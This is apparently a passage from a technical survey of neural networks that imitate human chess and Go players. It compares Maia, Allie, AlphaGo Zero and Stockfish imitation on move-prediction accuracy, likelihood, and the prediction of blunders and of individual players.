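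A limit on the network itself could also explain the result. All three ChessFormers ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play from game text alone. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size, also on game text, and ChessFormer's code builds on his. The players in his data had an average rating of 1690. His network scored 64% against a Stockfish level that he puts at about 1300, which implies a rating of about 1400. The two rating scales differ, but Karvonen also judges that the players were stronger than his network. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help to separate the explanations. If it played well above 1500, the smaller network's limits would explain the result, rather than the players' lack of variety.

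Differences between experts are easier to control in an artificial task. Zhang and colleagues simulated five experts who sort random points into ten classes, each using a version of the true rule with its own random errors. They then trained a simple model on 10,000 examples, each labelled by an expert chosen at random. The model beat the best expert when the experts' rules differed widely and the temperature was low. The experts' errors were independent by design, so this confirms that the vote works under the conditions the theory assumes, but the experiment did not test how closely chess players meet those conditions.

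Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test with questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered better at lower temperatures. However, nobody had limited the ability of the people whose writing the models learned from, or compared the models' scores with those people's scores. The experiment therefore supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show that any model outperformed the people it learned from.

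### Human games compared with self-play in Go

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared learning Go from human games with learning it without them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. The researchers also trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from the KGS server.

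Both networks learned by imitation, in a sense. The network trained on KGS games learned to match a fixed set of human moves. AlphaGo Zero used a tree search with its current network to choose each move, then trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner. Because the search plays better than the network alone, the network always had stronger play to imitate, and each improvement in the network made the next search stronger.

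| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting who won professional games |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days of training | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues plot both players' ratings over time and describe AlphaGo Zero as much stronger, but don't give the margin as a number. They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, although their table shows it had a larger error than AlphaGo Zero.

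Both players in these games used search, with 0.4 seconds per move. The result therefore shows that search built on human-trained predictions was weaker than search built on self-play. The experiment didn't test how the human-trained network would have fared without search against the amateurs it had learned from.

AlphaGo Zero won by larger margins against other programs. After three days of training, it beat, by 100 games to 0, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Unlike Zero, Master learned from human games before it trained against itself, but it also used hand-designed inputs and random playouts, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Master had already won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, so starting from human games evidently did not keep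 it at a human level once it trained to win.

The table also shows that AlphaGo Zero matched 49% of professional moves without training on any human games, only about five percentage points less than a network trained to imitate people. Much of the agreement must come from positions where professionals and a strong program both find the same good move. A high matching rate can therefore reflect skill as well as imitation.

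### Copying Stockfish

When the teacher is a chess engine, researchers can record its evaluation of every alternative as well as the move it chooses. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games, discarded the moves people had played, and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 530 million positions and 15.3 billion evaluated moves.

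They then compared three ways to copy Stockfish, using small networks of 9 million parameters. One network learned to predict Stockfish's best move, much as a human-move predictor learns from a person's move. Another learned the value of a position, which is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from it. A third learned the value of each possible move. In play, the first network chose the move it rated most probable, and the other two chose the option with the best value. The puzzles are positions in which the player must find a full sequence of correct moves.

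| What the network learned | Stockfish's best move found | Puzzles solved | Elo lead over the move copier, same number of games | Elo lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a position | 58.5% | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |

Part of the 492-point Elo lead comes from the amount of data, since a position with 30 legal moves supplies 30 examples of a move's value but only one example of a best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, the two that learned values played about equally well. Both were still about 250 Elo points ahead of the network that learned to copy moves, so they would score about 81% against it.

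The network that learned the value of positions found Stockfish's best move only 1.8 percentage points more often than the network that learned to copy Stockfish's moves, but it was 257 Elo points stronger. A player's strength also depends heavily on how good its moves are when it misses the best one. A best-move label doesn't show which of the other moves are nearly as good and which lose a piece, so the copying network had less to learn from about those moves. It also ranked the legal moves much less accurately. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training it on how strongly Stockfish favors each legal move would close most of the gap, but they didn't try it.

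Another possible reason is computation. The networks that learned values evaluated each legal move separately, which takes about 30 passes through the network per turn, while the network that copied moves needed one. Other engines tested in the same paper showed a similar difference. Without tree search, the value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained by self-play, played 126 points better than its policy network, and AlphaZero's value network played 215 points better than its policy network.

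Records of human games contain moves without values, so human-move predictors learn from the less informative kind of label. They have an advantage over the network that copied Stockfish's moves, because people choose different moves in similar positions, and those choices can reveal several acceptable moves where Stockfish supplies only one.

#### How far the copies fall short

The largest network in the study, with 270 million parameters, learned the value of each move from all 10 million games. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the Stockfish setting that labelled its data. In a tournament among engines, the network was rated 2299 and this Stockfish setting 2711. With a 412-point gap, the network should score about 9% of the points against Stockfish.

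Larger networks narrowed the gap, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. A stronger teacher made little difference to the small networks. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to label each move, the share of puzzles solved went from 84.0% to 83.3%. *CHSM8* reports a comparable result for human teachers. It trained copies of one network further on the moves of 14 individual players, ten of them among today's best, and each copy's strength stayed within 40 Elo points of its starting level.

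On Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against bots. People resign lost games sooner and rarely play bots, so the two ratings may not be comparable. Chess masters who reviewed the games also attributed the gap to how the network plays. It tends to make risky sacrifices, which people often fail to refute, and most of its losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder that the opponent punished.

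Unlike Stockfish, the copy could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. This could happen in overwhelmingly won positions because many moves had nearly the same top value and the network had no memory of its earlier moves. Each extra move added a small chance of a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by playing Stockfish's choice whenever the top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed it, so the published ratings include some help from Stockfish.

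The copy played even worse in unfamiliar positions. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 on Lichess at ordinary chess but only 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. The two ratings come from different pools of players, but a drop of more than 500 points suggests that the network relied heavily on the kinds of positions it had seen in training.

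These results fit the prediction that copies of strong players should fall short.

### A network that estimates its players' skill

Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million Lichess games in text form, then experimented on the trained networks. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. Neither received the players' ratings, but because strong and weak players choose different moves, a network could predict moves better by estimating the players' skill from earlier moves.

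To find out whether it does, Karvonen used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a game. Because a probe can compute so little, its success suggests that the network has already computed the fact. A probe on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of the squares on the board. Another used activations from moves 25 to 35 to sort players into those rated below 1550 and those above 2050, with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of the information is easy to extract from the text even without training the network.

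A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so Karvonen altered the activations and checked how the moves changed. In the board test, he erased a piece from the network's internal representation of the board but left the text of the game unchanged. The larger network's moves were then legal on the altered board 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the intervention.

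For skill, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The result is a list of numbers, v, that points from weak play towards strong play. During a game he added a multiple of it to the activations x at several layers:

x′ = x + αv

A positive α shifts the network towards strong play and a negative α towards weak play. Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0. One set of games started from the normal position, and the other started with 20 random moves. The table gives the networks' scores.

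| Network and start | Unaltered | Shifted towards strong play | Shifted towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games that began with 20 random moves, shifting the activations raised the larger network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%, equivalent to about 230 Elo points. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like those of very weak players, so the network goes on to predict weak moves. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The probe was trained on ordinary games, so its classifications of these games are less reliable, but the large effect of shifting the activations also supports his explanation.

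So the network had more ability than its play showed, at least in these games, and testing it only from random positions would have badly underestimated it. The normal games give much less evidence of hidden ability. There the shift added 2.7 percentage points for the larger network and 5.2 for the smaller one, or about 25 to 35 Elo points. Karvonen also tried several settings and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate small gains. He suggests that the networks had little room to improve because they were already imitating players better than themselves. The opposite shift had a much larger effect and weakened both networks by about 490 Elo points from the normal start.

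Skill estimation may also have contributed to ChessFormer's results. ChessFormer takes the whole game so far as input and has a very similar design, so it may also estimate its players' strength. At low temperature it makes fewer blunders, so its own moves look like those of the better players in its data. It might then predict those players' moves instead of the average player's. Its vote would give more weight to stronger players, whereas the theory assumes equal weights. Researchers could test this by having ChessFormer choose a move in the same position after two different sequences of moves, one careful and one clumsy.

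## How often the engines predict the human move

Researchers usually test a human-move predictor by measuring how often it picks the move the human played in games outside its training data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg established the standard method for chess in 2020. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bins, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, using only games in which both players fell in the same bin, and drew 10,000 games from each. They removed each side's first five moves, many of which players know by heart, and all moves made with under 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per bin. A good imitation of 1500-rated players should score highest on the 1500 bin and lower on the bins above and below it.

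### Weakened engines and Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened Stockfish as chess sites do, by limiting its search, in this case to between 1 and 15 half-moves ahead. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the versions that searched deepest were the best predictors at almost every level, so a short search does not make Stockfish play like a weak person. Even for an 1100-rated player, the best Stockfish predictor is the strongest version available, although it plays far better than that player. The versions limited to 11, 13 and 15 half-moves differed considerably in strength but hardly at all in accuracy.

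Leela Chess Zero gets stronger as it trains against itself, so its weaker versions are earlier ones. The best of eight versions matched 46% of human moves, but each version was about equally accurate for players of every skill level. One version matched 40% whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Bin where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 half-move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
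| Stockfish, 5 half-moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 half-moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weaker version | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, stronger version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players near the skill level it was trained on, and all of them were more accurate than every Stockfish and Leela version in all nine rating bins. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with one clearly best move as in positions with several good ones, so the lead didn't come only from easy recaptures.

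Most of the Maia networks best predicted the moves of players rated slightly above those they had learned from. This may be because a network's most probable move is like the result of a vote among the players it learned from, which leaves out some of their scattered errors. But stronger players may also just be easier to predict.

Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, even though a player rated 800 points above their opponent has an expected score of 99%. Differences in strength therefore show up in a minority of moves, so an average over all moves is not very sensitive to them.

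### From Maia to Maia-3

Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, assembled the test set that later work uses for comparison. It contains 884,049 positions from 2022 Lichess blitz games, with roughly equal numbers of games at each rating level, and again omits openings and time scrambles. Monroe and colleagues ran Maia-3 on the same positions. The margin of error on each figure is 0.1 points.

| Predictor | Parameters | Accuracy |
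|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, each game in ordinary chess notation and took its continuation as the prediction. It predicted human moves more accurately than both Maia and Maia-2. However, it had far more parameters and may have trained on more chess games than Allie, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better.

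Maia-2's lead of 0.4 points over Maia is much smaller than the lead of almost two points that Tang and colleagues reported. They tested on McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's games, where Maia-2 averaged 53.3% over three skill groups and the best single Maia network averaged 51.4%. But someone predicting a 2000-rated player's moves would not normally use the 1500 network. Choosing the best of the three Maia networks in their table for each group raises Maia's average to 52.4%, reducing the lead to 0.8 points.

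Prediction accuracy rose by a total of 5.5 points in the six years from Maia to Maia-3, and the improvement was uneven across skill levels. Maia-3 is up to five points more accurate than Allie at predicting the moves of very strong players, but its lead is much smaller for weak and average players.

### Earlier moves, the clock and the network's design

Monroe and colleagues retrained the smallest Maia-3 with parts changed to find out what improved its predictions. Its accuracy was 54.0% with only the current position as input and 55.4% with the previous seven positions added. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no further improvement. The gain from the added history shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves give the network information about the player.

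They also tested the part of the design they consider most important. Maia-3 treats the 64 squares as separate items and calculates how much each should influence every other, adjusting for where the pieces stand. For example, if a rook stands on one of two distant squares on the same file, one can affect the other, but otherwise it may not. Replacing this mechanism with simpler ones that ignore the position lowered accuracy by 0.7 or 0.8 points.

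Increasing Maia-3's size from 5 million to 79 million parameters also added 1.7 points overall, with a gain several times larger at high ratings than at low ones. Zhang and colleagues had found that doubling Allie's size made little difference, and concluded that it was mainly limited by the supply of human games. But the smallest Maia-3 comes within 0.3 points of Allie with one seventieth of the parameters, so Allie's design must have limited it too, unless Maia-3 does so well because its training games are more recent.

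None of these networks takes the time left on the clock as input. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) added it to a 15-million-parameter predictor trained on 117 million rapid games, and tested three versions on 100,000 positions from each of 11 rating bands.

| Otter's input, apart from the players' ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Current position | 47.6% |
| Position and the last 20 moves | 52.9% |
| Position, last 20 moves, time control and clock | 55.2% |

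Kumar S's conclusion that ignoring earlier moves is the main weakness of predictors such as Maia-2 seems too strong. Like Otter's simplest version, Maia-2 receives only the current position, yet its reported accuracy is 53.3%, compared with 47.6% for that version, although the two figures come from different games. Otter's gain from the added inputs is also suspiciously large over the first five moves by each side, where accuracy rises from 39.5% to 52.1%. That early in the game, the previous moves can usually be worked out from the position, apart from their order, so the history can add little. The simplest version probably just made poor use of the board. The 1.4 points that Maia-3 gained are a better guide to how much earlier moves help a good network.

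Otter's further gain of 2.4 points from the clock is harder to explain away, because the board doesn't show how much time is left. The gain was between 2.1 and 2.5 points in every rating band, even below 1100. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) provides separate evidence by comparing the quality of moves sampled at temperature 1. When players were critically short of time, a network without clock information outplayed them by 14.9 centipawns per move, or about a seventh of a pawn. With clock information, the difference was 1.4 centipawns. Most accuracy tests would miss this effect because they leave out the last 30 seconds on the clock.

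*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) attaches a language model to a Leela network so that a user can describe the players, the time control or the opening in words. On 25,000 Lichess positions with such descriptions, UniMaia matched 55.9% of the human moves and Allie 53.9%. Part of UniMaia's lead comes from descriptions that name the opening, which is information Allie doesn't receive. On the Allie test games, with the opening moves left in, Allie led by 56.4% to 55.5%. The Leela network on its own matched 41%. It plays much better than the 2020 versions of Leela but predicts human moves no better.

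Siu and Istead also tested the predictors on tournament games played in person. Allie was trained only on online blitz, yet it matched 55.7% of the moves in these games, including the openings.

### Why accuracy stops far below 100%

If 60% of players choose move A in a position, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, no predictor that receives only the position can be right more than 60% of the time. Across many positions, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of the most popular move. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position.

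More information can raise this ceiling. Suppose half of these players have plenty of time, and 90% of them choose A and 10% choose C. The other half are in a hurry, and 30% of them choose A, 60% B and 10% C. The overall shares are still 60%, 30% and 10%, but a predictor given the clock time can predict A for the first group and B for the second, and will be right 75% of the time.

Monroe and colleagues use the ceiling to explain why Maia-3 improved so little on weaker players. They divide a predictor's errors into those a better model could avoid and those caused by the players' own inconsistency. Weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for choosing a move are harder to learn, so larger networks have more room to improve.

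This account fits the results, though no one can measure the ceiling directly in positions that occur only once. The 50% figure may also depend on the input. Otter takes the clock as an input, and in slower games with the openings included, its accuracy was 49.5% for players rated below 1100 and 53.5% for those between 1100 and 1199. It rose to 57.4% for players in the 1900s and fell slightly to 56.8% for those at 2000 and above. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the best players are really less predictable or just harder to model.

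Few studies have tested how well people predict these moves, though human scores would be a useful comparison. In Go, Maddison and colleagues tested one person, a 6-dan co-author, on a random sample of their network's test positions, and the gap between the two scores was within the margin of error. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) tested more people, but on unfamiliar board games. Participants watched part of one match and predicted where a player should move. Their predictions gave the actual moves about as much probability as the paper's model of how people reason about new games did. Neither result shows how well a chess player would do on the positions given to Maia-3.

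### What a top-move score hides

Because people's choices vary, a model that imitates them faithfully needs the right probabilities as well as the right first choice. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, use a small example to show why accuracy can't test the probabilities. Ten people face the same position, and eight play move a while two play move b. Model A predicts 80% for move a and 20% for move b. Model B predicts 60% and 40%. Both models rank move a first, so both have 80% accuracy, although only model A has the right probabilities.

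Likelihood separates them. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the moves people played:

Model A: (0.8⁸ × 0.2²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.61

Model B: (0.6⁸ × 0.4²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.55

The likelihood is another form of the cross-entropy loss, equal to e raised to minus the average loss. It drops sharply if the model gave even one of the played moves a probability near zero.

Two predictors with identical accuracy can also differ greatly in playing strength. If move b loses a piece, model B loses it twice as often as model A under faithful sampling, though neither model ever loses it under top-choice play.

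Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is one divided by the likelihood, so lower is better. Maia-2 reduced it from 4.67 to 4.07, equivalent to raising the likelihood from about 0.21 to 0.25. Perplexity and accuracy rank the older networks differently. Even for players rated up to 1600, Maia 1900 had a lower perplexity than Maia 1100, but Maia 1100 was three points more accurate on McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's test games.

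Siu and Istead use another measure, expected accuracy, which is the ordinary average of the probabilities given to the human moves. When they trained UniMaia further with clock information and extra prediction tasks, its accuracy on a set of rapid games fell from 55.4% to 54.9%, but its expected accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.3%. They interpret this as better calibration, but the measure can't establish that because it rewards overconfidence. In the ten-person example, model A has an expected accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A model that gives 100% probability to move a gets 80%, even though its likelihood is zero.

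### Go players, rank by rank

Hsueh and Ikeda tested KataGo's Human SL network on both accuracy and likelihood. For each rank, they took 1,000 games between players of that rank from the Fox Go server and set the network to the same rank.

| Rank | Accuracy | Likelihood | Accuracy after distance adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 40.0% | 0.098 | 46.8% |
| 10 kyu | 44.4% | 0.125 | 50.2% |
| 1 kyu | 47.4% | 0.147 | 51.9% |
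| 3 dan | 49.7% | 0.167 | 53.4% |
| 6 dan | 54.0% | 0.214 | 56.5% |
| 9 dan | 56.3% | 0.247 | 57.8% |

As with Maia, the network predicted each group of players most accurately when set to a rank at or near theirs. Its accuracy for professionals was 55.5% on games from 2012 and 56.6% on games from 2022.

The adjustment in the last column corrects Human SL's tendency to sample moves too far from the opponent's last move. Go players, especially weak ones, tend to answer close to that move. Hsueh and Ikeda note that the network doesn't use the previous few positions as input. They multiplied each move's probability by a weight that falls with distance from the last move, then rescaled the probabilities. In one game between 1-kyu players, White answered a black stone by playing right beside it. The adjustment raised the probability of that reply from 7.7% to 41.3% and lowered the probability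 of a large capture elsewhere from 72.0% to 24.1%.

The adjustment added 6.8 points of accuracy at 16 kyu and 1.5 at 9 dan, so earlier moves help most with weak players in Go as well as in chess. The gain at 16 kyu also means that the low accuracy there is only partly due to the players' inconsistency. Hsueh and Ikeda chose the strength of the adjustment using the same games, which may slightly overstate the gains.

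### Changing the rating input

A predictor with a rating input should also change its predictions sensibly as that input rises. One strict test requires that the correct move's probability never fall, even slightly, between neighbouring ratings. Maia passed it in 1% of positions and Maia-2 in 27%.

Tang and colleagues also counted positions as transitional if the model's top choice was wrong up to some rating and right at every rating above it. About 17% of positions met this condition for Maia and 22% for Maia-2. The remaining positions aren't all failures, since many moves are easy enough for beginners to find or too hard for anyone in the rating range.

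Both tests use only the model's predictions and Stockfish's evaluations, not data on how often players at each rating found the move. A model could improve smoothly from one rating to the next and still be too strong at all of them. Real players may not improve smoothly in every position, so Tang and colleagues chose not to force Maia-2's predictions to improve with rating.

UniMaia's predictions also vary fairly smoothly with the requested rating, but only within the range of its training data. When Siu and Istead requested ratings far below that range, UniMaia partly reverted to stronger play, probably because of the Leela network it is built on.

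### Accuracy and playing strength

In Maddison and colleagues' Go experiments, larger networks were both more accurate and stronger, but the relationship broke down when they compared their networks with Clark and Storkey's. Each network played GNU Go, an older program that doesn't use a neural network:

| Network | Accuracy | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | 44.4% | 86% |
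| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers | 48.0% | 62% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 6 layers | 51.2% | 84% |

Clark and Storkey's network had the lowest accuracy of the three but won at least as often as the others. It was the only one that didn't receive the previous moves. Clark and Storkey thought that including them would harm play, which Maddison and colleagues call an interesting hypothesis but did not test. The networks also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that leaving out the previous moves caused this result.

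Accuracy counts every position equally, and most positions don't decide the game. One extra losing blunder in a 40-move game lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, and slightly better prediction of routine moves can hide it. Allie, for example, matches 87% of pawn promotions, where the choice is usually obvious. The test positions also come only from games between people, so they can't show how a predictor plays after its own mistakes lead to positions people rarely reach.

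Allie's accuracy rises as the game goes on and jumps near the end, but people who played against it complained particularly about its late-game blunders. Without search, it also did badly against opponents rated above 2400, even though it predicted such players' moves better than Maia did.

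## Whether the engines make the mistakes people make

A predictor can match more than half of the moves people play and still make different mistakes, because most moves in a game are not mistakes. To make the same mistakes as people, it has to err at the same rate, in the same positions and with the same wrong moves. Suppose players of a certain rating blunder on 10% of their moves. A program that played the best move 90% of the time and a random losing move otherwise would match that rate, but it would blunder as often in easy positions as in hard ones, and it might leave its queen open to an attack that any beginner would notice.

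### How often they err

Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and argues that any model trained on human games will do the same because blunders are too rare to affect the loss much. This is right for a model that always plays its top choice, since it blunders only when the blunder is the most popular move.

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when every move, even a rare one, gets its true probability, so a perfect predictor that samples its moves from those probabilities blunders as often as the players do.

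*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* tests this with moves sampled at temperature 1. The table covers positions where the player had less than 5% of their starting time left.

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock times as input | 11.4% |
| Same network, given the clock times of an unhurried game | 9.0% |
| Network trained without clock times | 9.5% |

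A predictor can blunder at almost exactly the human rate if it knows how much time the player has left. Without the clock, it learns an average of hurried and unhurried play, which also makes it slightly too weak when players have plenty of time. People's moves lost an average of 60 centipawns when they had more than half their time left and 136 when they had almost none. The blunder rates come from a single training run of each network, but the gap between the two networks' rates is large.

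Maia-3 can't have learned these errors directly, because Monroe and colleagues left time scrambles out of its training games. A clock-aware network of about the same size was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 at predicting moves overall, and 4.9 points more accurate when players were nearly out of time. When the researchers replaced the network's clock readings with readings from randomly chosen positions, 4.3 of those 4.9 points disappeared.

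Hurried moves were also easier to predict, even though they were worse. A smaller clock-aware network matched 59.1% of the moves that people made with almost no time left, compared with 54.8% when they had plenty. Players in a hurry may rely more on habit, but they also tend to be in different kinds of positions by then, so the clock may not be the whole reason.

### Which positions people get wrong

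McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a person's next move would be a blunder, without having to predict the move itself. One version received only the board, and another also received facts a spectator could know, such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. Training used 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set held nine million of each, so guessing would score 50%.

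| Method | Board only | Board and other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network based on AlphaZero's design | 67.7% | 71.7% |

These scores would look less impressive in ordinary games, where most moves aren't blunders. If people blundered on one move in ten and the best network was right 71.7% of the time both when they blundered and when they didn't, only 22% of its blunder warnings would be correct.

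McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried their Maia move predictors on this task and found that the specialised networks did far better. That suggests Maia only partly captured where people go wrong. But they give no figures for the comparison, and Maia lacked some information that the best blunder network had, including the clock.

A single blunder may be bad luck, so the researchers also looked at positions that had occurred more than ten times in the data. Their introduction describes these as positions that hundreds of people have faced, but the cutoff was much lower. They trained networks to predict from the board whether more than 10% of the players in a position had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time on a balanced test set of about 119,000 positions. Blunders therefore cluster in particular positions, and a network can recognise many of them without knowing who is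 playing.

The true clustering is probably stronger than this score indicates, because the labels are unreliable for positions with few players. If a position occurs 11 times and each player has a 20% chance of blundering, there is about a one in three chance that at most one of them blunders and the position counts as safe. The test also includes almost no middlegame positions, because they rarely repeat. And it doesn't record which wrong move people chose, so it can't distinguish positions where everyone makes the same mistake from those where people make different ones.

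#### Position, skill and time

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared how well the position, the players' ratings and the time left on the clock predict a blunder. They used endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. This let them define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs in online games and 880,000 from tournaments among the world's strongest players.

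They measured a position's danger by its blunder potential, β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple model fits the results fairly well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, so that

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these approximate blunder rates:

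| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. Among amateurs, a 20-percentage-point increase in that share raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did.

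Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict blunders on a balanced set of 600,000 amateur decisions. It was right 75% of the time using only features of the position, 55% using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to the position features didn't improve its accuracy. In a quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and were asked in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, and the program was right 79% of the time.

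Skill still matters. Ratings explained little in this test because the positions varied enormously in danger. When Anderson and colleagues compared players who had faced the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy and time alone with 54%. Small differences on each move also add up over a game. But the positions were simple endgames, and the amateurs had only three minutes each for the whole game, so ratings and time could matter more in a complicated middlegame at a slower pace.

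Anderson and colleagues also found several common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they show, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had no reason to give up the win on purpose. An engine that copies people accurately should blunder more often in such positions as its rating setting rises. So a predictor that fails the strict test of steady improvement with rating may sometimes be predicting human play correctly.

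### Whether they choose the same wrong move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted their test positions by the quality of the human move. All the predictors generally became less accurate as the moves got worse, but the Maia networks were almost always more accurate than the Leela versions, even on large blunders.

Even a perfect predictor can have lower accuracy on blunders, because accuracy counts only its top choice. If 70% of players find the right move and the other 30% split evenly among three blunders, its top choice matches everyone who found the right move and nobody who blundered. A predictor's top choice can match a blunder only if it expects that blunder more than any other single move, which is mostly the case for the shared errors described earlier. Maia's lead over Leela on large blunders is therefore evidence that it has learned some of the traps that many players fall into,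 but we can't infer from it whether Maia gives the right probabilities to mistakes that few people make.

#### Copies of one player

Players also have mistakes of their own. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took Maia 1900 and trained it further on the games of a single player, repeating this for 400 players. On games held out of training, and ignoring each side's first five moves, the personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the Maia network nearest the player's rating. The gain depended on how much the person had played:

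| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the general one, probably because it memorised those games instead of learning the player's habits.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then used the models to identify players. They ran all 400 on a set of games by one unnamed player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.

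| Games available | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A small advantage on each move is enough for this. If a model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anyone else's, it gets about 1,650 of 3,000 moves right for its own player and 1,500 for a stranger. Chance typically shifts either total by only about 27. But much of the success with few games comes from opening habits, as the drop from 86% to 47% shows.

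For comparison, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried to identify players by how many centipawns their moves lost, which worked at most 1.4% of the time. The moves people choose are therefore a very good guide to who they are, but the size of their errors is a poor one.

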